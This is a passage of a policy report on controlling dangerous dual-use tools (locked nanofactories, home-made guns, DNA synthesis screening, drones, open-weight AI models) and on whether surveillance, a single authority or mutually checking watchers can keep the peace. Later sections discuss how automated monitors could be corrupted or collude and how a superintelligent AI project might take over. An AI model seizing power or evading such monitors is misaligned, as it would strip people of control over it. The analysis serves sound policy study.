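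The number of choke points for a fabricator depends on its closure, meaning how much of itself it can make. If a machine can make everything except its chips, governments have one good choke point, the supply of chips. If a new design lets it make the chips too, governments can only try to control energy, raw materials and designs.

### Locks in the machine

In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed letting almost everybody own a nanofactory designed not to make weapons. They separated control of the factory from control of its products. A car made by a nanofactory can't copy itself, so governments could regulate most products much as they do now, but the factory itself would need much stricter control.

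The proposed factory would be about the size of a microwave oven and would need approval from a central controller before making anything. The controller would keep a library of approved designs, each with a cryptographic signature, which is a code that outsiders cannot forge. The factory would not run a design without a valid signature. Some designs could carry conditions, so that only a doctor could order certain medical tools. The factory would report attempts to open it and permanently disable itself if someone disconnected it. It could copy itself freely, because each copy would have the same restrictions.

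Inventors could still make new products from ready-made blocks, each smaller than a bacterium and containing about a billion atoms. A block might contain a motor or a computer, but none would contain the machinery for placing molecules, so nobody could combine blocks into a new kind of nanofactory. Software could check most designs automatically, and people would examine the risky ones.

Phoenix and Treder thought the lock could be made "virtually unbreakable", though they recognised that a single failure would be disastrous. Anyone who made an unrestricted factory could distribute copies of it. If copying takes an hour, as they assumed, one unlocked factory could become more than a thousand in ten hours, given enough feedstock. The controller could switch off only the factories that still had a lock.

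They also argued against making the rules too strict, since frustrated buyers would create a black market or build their own machines. A second development project would be much easier than the first, so they wanted the restricted factory to be widely available. Wide distribution removes one reason to build an illegal factory, but it also gives far more people a chance to break the lock, a problem they did not resolve.

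*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends a related safeguard called broadcast architecture, in which the machines do not store their complete instructions and must receive them from outside. This should prevent accidents, because a machine that loses the signal stops. It is less reliable against an owner who can send the instructions.

Trager's example of a lock that has worked is the permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States developed these links and shared the technology with the Soviet Union. But the government that owns the weapon wants the lock and guards it. A lock on a private nanofactory would have to work against some of the owners, who could experiment with it at home for years.

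### Licences, screening, secrecy and policing

Governments can also let only trusted people use a tool. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI companies verify their customers' identities, so that a virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not. The companies could withdraw access from anyone who tried to misuse it. Licensing greatly reduces the number of people who have a tool, but those who still have it are often the most capable. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an American army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

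Sellers can screen orders as well as customers, but they will get many false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose one order in a million is dangerous, and a test catches 99 percent of dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Staff would investigate about 10,000 harmless orders for every dangerous one they caught. They need a quick way to clear honest customers, or they will start approving orders without looking. Screening also protects people much less if some sellers do not take part.

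Secrecy works best when few people know the secret. If each of m developers has an independent chance e of leaking it in a year, the chance that it stays secret for t years is

(1 − e)^(m × t)

If five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance per year of leaking the secret, it has a 77 percent chance of lasting one year and a 28 percent chance of lasting five. With twenty developers, it has only a 36 percent chance of lasting one year. Outsiders may also discover it themselves.

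Policing after an attack can stop the attacker from trying again and deter others. It helps little if the first attack kills millions, but it can work well against weapons that kill a few people at a time, provided the police can identify the attacker. Serial numbers help with this, but many home-made weapons have none.

### Home-made guns

American police have recovered many more of these weapons since 2017. The Justice Department counted 92,702 suspected home-made guns between 2017 and 2023 and linked nearly 1,700 of them to homicides. The table compares national figures with those for California, which Campus Safety's *What Are Ghost Guns and Are They Being Used in School Shootings?* lists by year.

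| Year | Recovered in the United States | Recovered in California |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | 326 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 10,877 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 8,340 |

The first home-made guns that police recovered were typically pistols built from kits, according to *Privately Made Firearms*, a report by the ATF, the federal agency that regulates guns. Kit sellers argued that a box of unfinished parts was not legally a gun, so they did not need to add a serial number or check the buyer's background. In 2022 the ATF issued a rule that treats a kit as a gun if a buyer can readily turn it into one. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion mentioned a kit that a beginner had turned into a working gun in 21 minutes.

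Recoveries of home-made guns rose by less than 1 percent between 2022 and 2023, the smallest increase on record. The Trace (2025), a news site that covers guns, suggests that the rule may be having an effect. California, which banned parts without serial numbers in 2022, recovered 23 percent fewer home-made guns in 2023 than in 2021. If the state and national counts are comparable, recoveries in the rest of the country more than doubled over the same period.

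Kits were a choke point because a few companies sold most of them. Everytown (2025), which campaigns for stricter gun laws, reports that recoveries of guns made from Polymer80 kits, a leading brand, have fallen 43 percent since 2022, following lawsuits and regulation. It also found that police were recovering more 3D-printed guns. The ruling on kits does not stop people from printing guns at home, because no company sells them a nearly finished weapon.

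Some legislators therefore want to control the printer. A New York bill from 2025 would require a background check to buy a 3D printer that can make guns. In early 2026, legislators in New York, Washington State and California considered requiring printers to recognise and block gun designs. This is a simple version of Phoenix and Treder's lock, but harder to apply to a printer that runs any file than to a factory that runs only signed files. A gun part can resemble a harmless bracket, so the software would either block some brackets or miss some gun parts. The rules would also do little about printers that people already own or build themselves, as RepRap's users do.

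Weingarten (2025) calculates in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces* that home-made guns were still only 5.4 percent of the guns the ATF traced in 2023. But this share may be low more because Americans can easily buy factory-made guns than because the government controls home-made ones. The ATF also warns that it is hard to know how many people make guns at home, because nobody has to keep records of these guns.

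### DNA synthesis

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies. Most large companies compare each order with the genes of known dangerous organisms and check who is buying. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, do this voluntarily. The group estimates that its members hold about 80 percent of the market.

American law relies heavily on this goodwill. A 2024 federal framework required institutions with government research money to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not require every company to screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would require screening, and the European Commission proposed similar rules for the EU in December 2025. The Carnegie Endowment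 (2024) argues that biology is outpacing the "outdated, underpowered, and under-resourced" international arrangements meant to keep it safe.

Screening software also has to be updated as AI design tools improve. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that the software had missed many versions of known toxins that AI had redesigned. They kept the problem secret for a short time while they worked with the software's makers to improve it, then published their findings.

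Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA without sending each design to a company. Most make only short pieces, and many need chemicals from the manufacturer. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine, sell supplies only to approved customers, and program the machine to screen every design. A synthesiser with these controls would come close to Phoenix and Treder's restricted factory. The controls would be less effective if another manufacturer sold machines without them, or if laboratories could make longer pieces from generic supplies.

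Private companies now drive much of this technology, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks* argues that this limits what treaties between states can achieve. Ordering DNA has become cheap and routine, but few people have had the skill to turn it into a working pathogen, and that has slowed the spread of biological weapons more than screening DNA orders has. Screening is still a useful barrier, but if AI supplies the skill, screening will have to stop many more people than it does now.

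### Small drones

Small drones spread with little resistance because they were useful and cheap long before governments saw them as a serious threat. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from consumer drones in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In the United States, owners have registered more than 800,000 drones. American rules require most drones to broadcast their identity and position in flight. This helps police find careless pilots, but attackers have no reason to comply.

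DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, used to build in a stronger restriction that stopped its drones from flying near airports and other sensitive places without permission. In January 2025 the company replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, saying that responsibility belonged to the operator. American law had not required the blocks, so DJI could remove them with a software update.

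Parts are a better choke point. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many countries depend on Chinese manufacturers for important drone components. China has restricted exports of some drones and parts since 2023, and the United States stopped approving new foreign-made models in December 2025. Both governments were mainly concerned with rival states. Neither measure does much about drones people already own, and American factories may eventually replace the imports.

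Trager thinks it may be impossible to stop simple AI from spreading in small drones. He is more hopeful about large swarms because, although anyone can copy the software, the hardware still takes the resources of a large organisation. Individuals can already buy a drone that could kill a few people, but they cannot easily buy and prepare ten thousand without someone noticing. Since December 2025, trained state and local police in the United States have had legal authority to disable dangerous drones, a power previously held mostly by federal agencies.

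### Open-weight models and secret findings

Companies can keep a dangerous model on their own computers, check what users ask and close accounts. They lose this control when they publish the model's weights. Users can then remove the safeguards, and no company or government can recall the copies. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They do not think companies can keep weights from a determined superpower, and would concentrate on keeping them from terrorists.

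Current law is much weaker than this. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, including when they publish the models' weights. California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans since January 2026. Neither law bans publishing weights outright, and the American government's 2025 AI plan encouraged it.

Cost and commercial secrecy have delayed open-weight models more than regulation has. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that they were about a year behind the best closed models. In late 2025, using a broader measure, it put the average gap at about three months. The best open-weight models, now mostly Chinese, are still some months behind. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a model that is six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. That is a large difference, but it offers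 little protection once the weaker model is dangerous too. If the gap is six months, an open-weight model could in 2027 match GPT-6 Astra's success against the AI Security Institute's hardest network.

Chip controls make it harder to train such a model, but they help much less once anyone can download it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single consumer graphics card could run models about as good as the best ones from a year earlier or less. Running thousands of copies at once still requires a data centre, so the controls limit the scale of an attack more than they limit access to the model.

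A recent test of secrecy involved cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and run any further work through a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

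This supports Karnofsky's view that people become more cautious when they recognise a danger, since the companies warned the government and it responded before the findings became public. But the agency asked only two companies, and did not order them to comply. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If other models soon find the same weaknesses, secrecy will have helped only if banks and software companies have replaced the vulnerable methods by then.

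### Falling costs

*How Powerful AI Gets Cheap* (Felix Choussat, 2025) argues that falling costs will undo control of AI, citing governments' failure to control cryptography. In 1943 the US Navy paid about $50,000 each, roughly $1 million today, for the machines it used to break German codes. Cryptography remained expensive for decades, and the American government kept a near-monopoly on it. In the 1970s, academic researchers rediscovered and published methods that government scientists had found in secret a few years earlier. Ordinary people could not use these methods widely until personal computers became powerful enough in the early 1990s. By 2000, export controls on cryptography had largely collapsed.

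Choussat thinks AI will follow the same path as training costs fall. His companion essay, *AI and Cheap Weapons*, argues that cheap models could then help people develop cheaper weapons. This would also weaken controls on physical inputs, because guarding uranium does not stop someone from designing a weapon that does not need it.

Falling costs also make enforcement harder. Suppose ten organisations can afford to train a dangerous model, the cost halves every year, and each halving doubles the number that can afford it. After ten years, inspectors would have to watch about 10,000 organisations. Governments could reduce the maximum permitted size of training runs each year, but the limit would then restrict more and more harmless projects.

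Choussat illustrates the fall in cost with a model that could give expert advice in every science. He uses an older estimate that training it might take 10^35 calculations, about ten billion times as many as GPT-4. That estimate now looks far too high, since AI has made major discoveries in mathematics with vastly fewer calculations. If it is too high, governments have less time than his example implies.

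Costs do not fall this way for everything. Centrifuges made uranium enrichment cheaper, but it still takes a specialised plant that no individual could run at home. Cryptography also differs from weapons, as Choussat acknowledges, because it mostly protects people, so companies and citizens had good reasons to oppose the controls. Governments may try harder to control something that threatens them. Choussat expects the United States and China to cooperate for this reason, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons, but he is unsure that they will recognise the danger quickly enough. He thinks a stable equilibrium might survive if several states or blocs had superintelligent AI, but not if everyone who could afford a $100 million training run had it.

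Hendrycks and colleagues accept that restrictions are not a permanent solution. They want to use the delay to strengthen power grids and water systems and to stockpile protective equipment. Whether the delay is long enough depends on how fast this work goes. For example, masks that stop half the particles breathed out and half those breathed in would have to cover about 89 percent of contacts to end an outbreak with an R0 of 3. If a country relied instead on air filters that gave the same protection, and each year fitted them in places that account for another 20 percent of contacts, it would need about four and a half years to reach that coverage. At 5 percent a year it would need almost eighteen years, and few of the controls on private tools look likely to last that long.

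Governments have used a delay well at least once. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold smallpox virus, and after the attacks of 2001 the United States bought enough vaccine for its whole population. Wittes's imaginary student gets around the vaccine by altering the virus so that it infects vaccinated people.

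## One authority or mutual checks

If the controls on private tools fail before the defences are ready, some writers would give a single authority the power to watch everybody and stop anyone who breaks the rules. Others would have many armed parties watch and restrain each other. Compromises include letting a few powers keep the tools, or letting everyone buy what the tools make but not the tools themselves.

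Taking the tools away might keep the peace, but it would not show that a world can be stable while many people still have them.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom's first remedy is preventive policing reliable enough to stop even people no punishment would deter. His most extreme version is the "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police.

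Bostrom calculates that the system would take less than 1 percent of world GDP, at $140 per person per year, and lower spending on ordinary crime might cover the cost. The number of officers needed depends on how often the software raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags each of eight billion people once a year, and an officer needs five minutes to clear each case, about 230,000 officers have to work an eight-hour shift every day. If it wrongly flags everyone once a day, the number is 83 million.

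Missed attackers are a bigger problem. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is impossible to deter, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city and the system stopped 99.9 percent of them, eight cities would still be lost. If a single attack could end civilisation, keeping the expected number of successful attacks to 0.01 would require the system to miss no more than one attacker in 800,000. No police force comes close to that rate, although none has had continuous video of everybody.

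The system would also have to cover every country. A holdout with 1 percent of the world's population would have about 80 such people. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refused to join because its constitution protects privacy. He therefore adds a second remedy, global governance strong enough to make every state take part. Such governance could also order states to give up weapons that reward a first strike, send inspectors, and perhaps keep a nuclear arsenal in case a state cheated. Surveillance inside each country would not be enough for this, and Bostrom suspects it might even make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people.

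People could keep their fabricators under this arrangement, so it addresses the original question. The peace would last as long as the watchers were competent and honest.

### A system on standby

Bostrom suggests building a system like this in advance and leaving most of it switched off, rather than waiting until a particular danger appears. The system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days before an attack. He admits that building it early would create "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on.

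As a safeguard, he proposes requiring several independent parties to approve each use and showing officials only the information they need. Suppose there are five keyholders, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt. If all five must agree, the chance that all are corrupt is one in 100,000. But if each also has a 1 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the system fails to start in about 5 percent of emergencies. Requiring only three of the five almost eliminates those failures, but raises the chance that corrupt keyholders can approve a use by themselves to nearly 1 percent. The safeguard is much weaker if one government appoints all five.

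Bostrom also argues that a careful project in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by making a hasty one unnecessary. He expects that if several cities had been destroyed, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. This is a good reason to plan early, but a government that had built the careful system could still use it harshly after an attack.

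### An agreement among states

Gubrud wanted strong international control without a world government, which he feared could become a global tyranny. *Nanotechnology and International Security* ends by calling for an integrated security system that would be "in effect a single global regime". Countries would keep their local laws and customs but give up some of their freedom to arm and defend themselves independently. They would let their treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory. Gubrud thought partners could at least confirm that nobody was producing nanotechnological weapons in huge numbers or preparing the facilities to do so, even though a ban on such weapons might seem impossible to verify.

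The danger is that a country might withdraw during a crisis. If its machines copied themselves every fifteen minutes, its stock would grow sixteenfold in each hour that other countries spent deciding what to do, until materials ran short. Gubrud therefore wanted the system in place before any serious confrontation. He also wanted a treaty against weapons in orbit, and an agreement on who owns resources in space and the oceans before anyone could exploit them. But he saw that only a public afraid of war naturally supports arms control, and that the public is least afraid when agreement would be easiest.

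This would help with arms races between states, but each government would still have to deal with private owners in its own territory. Gubrud's system could therefore support preventive policing but not replace it.

### The case for a decisive advantage

Agreement may be unnecessary if one party is strong enough to impose the rules. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making authority at the highest level. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI. If the only goal is to prevent devastation, Bostrom says, one superpower able to impose safety measures on everyone else in an emergency would in theory be enough.

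A recent version of this argument starts from the premise that attacking is easy. If defences cannot stop the weapons, and deterrence becomes less reliable as the number of owners grows, someone has to keep the tools from spreading. They would need a decisive advantage, or the people losing their tools could resist. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* applies this argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that broad access to AI that can create better AI and new weapons is unlikely to stay stable, so concentrated power might be the least bad practical option. It points out that past balances of power lasted because rulers depended on the people they governed and had limited information and force.

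The same observation is a reason to fear concentrated power, because a ruler whose machines do the work, the fighting and the spying no longer depends on anyone. The essay predicts that rulers with an obedient ASI and no rivals would feel so safe that they would behave better and, over time, become better people. It puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10 percent. Nobody has ever held such power, so there is little evidence for either the prediction or the figure.

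If machines could make nearly everything, a ruler could provide everyone else with a comfortable life and give up very little. But some rulers want obedience more than they want their people to be comfortable. North Korea's nuclear weapons help protect its government from foreign attack, and its people have nothing comparable to use against that government.

If a singleton confiscated the tools, many people would no longer hold them, and this report's question would no longer apply. If it left the tools in private hands, it would need surveillance much like the kind Bostrom describes.

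### Mistakes that nobody can correct

A country can become a tyranny and later recover, partly because outsiders can show its people a better way to live or help them resist. Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could prove the ideology wrong.

Suppose that any government has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a tyranny. If there are many countries, and each tyranny has about a 3.3 percent chance each year of ending, then in the long run about 23 percent of countries are tyrannies, and people can leave some of them. If there is one world government with the same 1 percent risk, and it can't recover once it becomes a tyranny, the chance that everyone lives under tyranny is 63 percent after a century and 87 percent after two. Keeping that chance below 10 percent for a century would require a yearly risk of about 0.1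 percent.

Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future*, argues that the risk would probably be higher than for an ordinary government. The greater the power, the more people compete for it, and the less likely it is that they all have good intentions. Criminals could also blackmail well-meaning officials. The chapter also cites Hanson's warning that if a world government destroyed itself, it might destroy civilisation too, whereas other powers could replace a single failed state.

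Many states might also fight to prevent such an authority from forming. Powell's model of declining powers shows how strong this motive could be. In the version where the rising side sets the terms, with a discount factor of 0.9, a state that expected to have no chance of resisting once the authority existed would fight now if it had more than a 20 percent chance of winning, even if the war destroyed half of everything. Guaranteed seats and vetoes could make joining more attractive, but only if the authority could not later abolish them.

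The present arrangement is also dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades threatening each other with nuclear war and achieved only limited disarmament, although Bostrom estimates that giving up most of their weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Choosing a world government could be reasonable if its yearly risk of tyranny were lower than the yearly risk of catastrophe while waiting for voluntary agreement, but nobody has reliable estimates of either risk.

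### Watchers who watch each other

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, and her colleagues Miller and Duettmann look for a way to prevent mass attacks without having to trust one ruler. They consider several ways to monitor people. If only the authorities can watch, they tend to abuse the information. If everyone can watch everyone else, including the authorities, corruption is harder to hide but nobody has any privacy. Peterson and her colleagues prefer automatic monitors that keep their recordings hidden from people unless they detect something that everyone has agreed in advance should raise an alarm. Borrowing from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, the Foresight Institute compares this to a bomb-sniffing dog, which can find explosives without revealing what else is in the bag.

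The monitors would also watch each other and be able to use force. If one failed or started an attack, the others would act against it immediately. Peterson and colleagues say the whole system would have an "effective monopoly of force". Hobbes's ruler has the same monopoly, but here the power would be divided so that no single part could rule alone. This is the most direct attempt to answer the original question, because many parties could keep the tools and peace would depend on all of them together.

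Dividing the power can make the system much harder to corrupt. Suppose nine equally strong watchers each have an independent 5 percent chance of becoming corrupt within ten years. The chance that at least five do is about one in 30,000, compared with one in 20 for a single authority. But if all nine run the same software, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw that gives control of them all, the combined risk is about 1 percent. Nine watchers are then only about five times safer than one, instead of about 1,500 times.

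For this reason, Peterson and colleagues consider secure computers necessary for the rest of the plan. Their best example is seL4, an operating system core that has a mathematical proof of security and withstood an attack by expert testers. But the proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers describe, which it sometimes does not. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program changes data it has no permission to touch by repeatedly accessing nearby parts of the memory chip.

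Most computers lack even this much protection. Peterson and colleagues wrote that engineers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but that companies had built trillions of dollars' worth of software on insecure foundations. They proposed growing a secure system alongside the old one until it could take over, as personal computers did with mainframes. They feared that after a major attack, organisations would put even more money into familiar methods that do not work. They also expected that software would become able to find and exploit unknown flaws during an attack, and AI models can now do this in tests. Secure foundations are therefore more urgent, and there is less time to build them.

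A government can easily abandon such safeguards, as the US National Security Agency did with its surveillance program ThinThread. William Binney, then a senior official at the agency, designed the program to encrypt information about individuals until a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar program without those protections. Engineers had already built a working prototype, so the obstacle was not mainly technical.

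### Collusion, delay and falling behind

Watchers could see another watcher attack somebody, but some kinds of misconduct, such as secretly passing on private information, would be hard for them to see. Foresight Institute hopes that cryptography will help, for example by letting a monitor prove that it followed the rules without revealing what it saw. An honest monitor could still reach the wrong conclusion if someone fed it false readings, because cryptography cannot show that a camera is pointing at the right room.

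The watchers could also collude. If a majority agreed to rule everyone else, they could use the system's surveillance and weapons to do it. Five large states could easily meet to plan this. Thousands of watchers would find it harder to conspire, but also harder to agree on who had broken the rules.

Automatic enforcement would save time, but it would remove a safeguard that Foresight Institute considers important, which is that soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Machines generally obey unless somebody has designed them to refuse. The chapter recommends that any machine able to kill people should record what it does, and that the public should eventually see the recordings. It suggests allowing a twenty-year delay at first and trying to shorten it later. Recording might discourage some abuses, but it could not undo a battle that a false alarm had already started.

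All the watchers also have to keep up as the tools improve. Suppose ten watchers start with equal forces, and nine of them double their forces every year while the tenth learns to double every six months. After about three years and two months, the tenth is as strong as the other nine combined. With a hundred watchers at the start, one that doubles every six months matches the rest combined after about six years and eight months. If the nine double every day and the tenth every half day, the nine have just over three days to notice and respond.

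Sharing improvements would help keep the forces equal. Peterson and colleagues already want open designs so that the public can trust the system, but a party that expects a discovery to give it control has a reason to keep it secret. There is also gradual pressure to concentrate power. *resilience via fragmented power* argues that concentrating power is often more efficient, so people who want to keep it divided have to accept some loss of efficiency. Voters and officials may also become less willing to pay for spare watchers after years without an attack.

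Starting the shared defence may be the hardest step. Everyone would be safer if all parties switched it on together, but whoever finished first could use the same machines to attack. Fear that a rival might do this gives each party a reason to strike first. Peterson and colleagues say they have no simple answer. Foresight Institute also worries that a shield could become a permanent military takeover, and notes that if either the United States or China could build a version with privacy protections, it could also build one without them.

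Defence pacts and trade might help keep the peace. Foresight Institute cites the Peace of Westphalia, the 1648 settlement after which many European powers balanced each other for centuries before the arrangement collapsed. This is encouraging evidence that peace does not need one ruler, but those powers still fought many wars, and a similar number between owners of mass-killing weapons could be fatal.

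### Yudkowsky and Miller

Mark Miller, a computer scientist and one of Peterson's co-authors, debated this choice with Yudkowsky for four hours in 2025. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* summarises their positions. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty banning anyone from building superintelligence. Miller thinks such a pause would make a superintelligent singleton more likely, which he considers the greatest danger.

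If most projects obeyed a pause and a secret one continued, the secret project could finish with no close rivals. Without a pause, several projects might finish at about the same time and restrain each other. But Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that one AI project might be able to take over even after years of sharing discoveries. If he is right, keeping projects at a similar level now would not guarantee that they could restrain each other later.

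Peterson and colleagues concede to Bostrom that a sudden jump to superintelligence is more likely than a gradual one, although their plan would be safer with a gradual one. They argue that if people could control the first superintelligence well enough to give it good goals, they could also stop it from taking over and could distribute the technology widely. This works only if people have enough control and enough time, and Yudkowsky doubts they would have either.

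They also argue that civilisation has already survived many superintelligences, such as corporations and states, because these have different aims and mostly have to cooperate. But corporations and states depend on human workers and often move at human speed. A group of AIs that could copy themselves and run their own factories might not need people. According to Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, the debate covered how such coalitions would behave. Whether they would include people is crucial, because a lasting peace among AIs would be of little use to people if it ignored their interests.

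Yudkowsky's treaty would remove the premise that many individuals can build such weapons, since nobody would have the most dangerous tool. Governments would have to find every serious project, and they have at least some experience of finding large industrial ones. Miller would instead leave powerful AI with many parties and try to make that stable. The balance would have to survive every major improvement, and nobody has experience of a balance among superintelligences.

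### A few powers

A few states, rather than one ruler or thousands of watchers, could keep the advanced tools, deny them to everyone else and check each other. If one made a terrible mistake, the others could still resist or offer an alternative. They could also communicate more easily than a large crowd. Private people would not hold the tools, so this arrangement also removes the premise that many individuals can build weapons that build further weapons.

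Barnett and Scher compare this with other ways of governing advanced AI. In one, states build an "Off Switch" and eventually use it. The switch consists of the laws, institutions and technical controls needed to stop dangerous AI development. In another, the United States tries to gain control of AI worldwide. They also consider light regulation much like today's and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. The table shows how they rate the risks. Lock-in means that a harmful order, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent.

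| Arrangement | Misuse | War | Loss of control of AI | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US control | Low | High | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Low | High | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgements rather than calculations, and Barnett and Scher favour the halt, which they rate best, but the pattern is still informative. They rate the risk of misuse as low in every arrangement that keeps powerful AI away from most people, and high in the one that would probably lead to its open release. They do not rate the risk of lock-in as low in any arrangement.

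Barnett and Scher explain that the sabotage arrangement requires each project to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and other private groups, but open enough for rival states to see its progress and interfere. This is possible while states are much better than private groups at breaking into computers. As AI makes skilled attacks easier, that gap may shrink, and private groups may then be able to breach the same projects that states can.

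A rival state also does little to protect people from their own government. Two superpowers might prevent each other from conquering the world while each ruled its own population without restraint. They could also cooperate to keep everyone else disarmed and divide the world between them. Unless smaller countries had a say in the rules and a share of the benefits, they would have a strong reason to build the tools in secret.

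### Products without the tools

Most people who want a fabricator probably want it for what it can make. Bostrom suggests that governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine. Companies that run AI models on their own computers already work similarly, since customers receive the answers but not the model. A nanofactory service could deliver medicines, solar panels and furniture in the same way.

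Inspectors would then have to watch perhaps fifty providers instead of a million owners. A provider could refuse a dangerous order and report the customer, and a government could close a provider that did not check its orders. Unlike Phoenix and Treder's locked nanofactory, the machine would stay with the provider. Outsiders would therefore have fewer chances to tamper with it, though employees would still have access.

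The providers would need to compare records, because each might see only part of what a customer was making. They would also need to keep customers from assembling the products into a new fabricator. As the tools improve, a harmless-looking set of parts might become enough to make one, so inspectors would have to keep revising the list of permitted products.

Customers might want their own machines for privacy, for lower prices or because they fear a provider could cut them off. That fear would be reasonable if a government could order providers to stop serving its critics. Many competing providers in different countries would make this abuse harder, but inspectors would have more providers to watch, and a dangerous customer refused by one could try more of the others. Courts could help by reviewing refusals of service, at least where they are independent.

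Under this arrangement, individuals could no longer use the tools to build weapons that build further weapons, but many of the tools' benefits would remain widely available. Some people would still obtain weapons, but a person with ten armed drones could not turn them into a thousand, so police could deal with the drones much as they deal with other illegal weapons. Pathogens are different because they copy themselves, so the providers would have to catch almost every dangerous order, and cities would still need air filters in case one got through.
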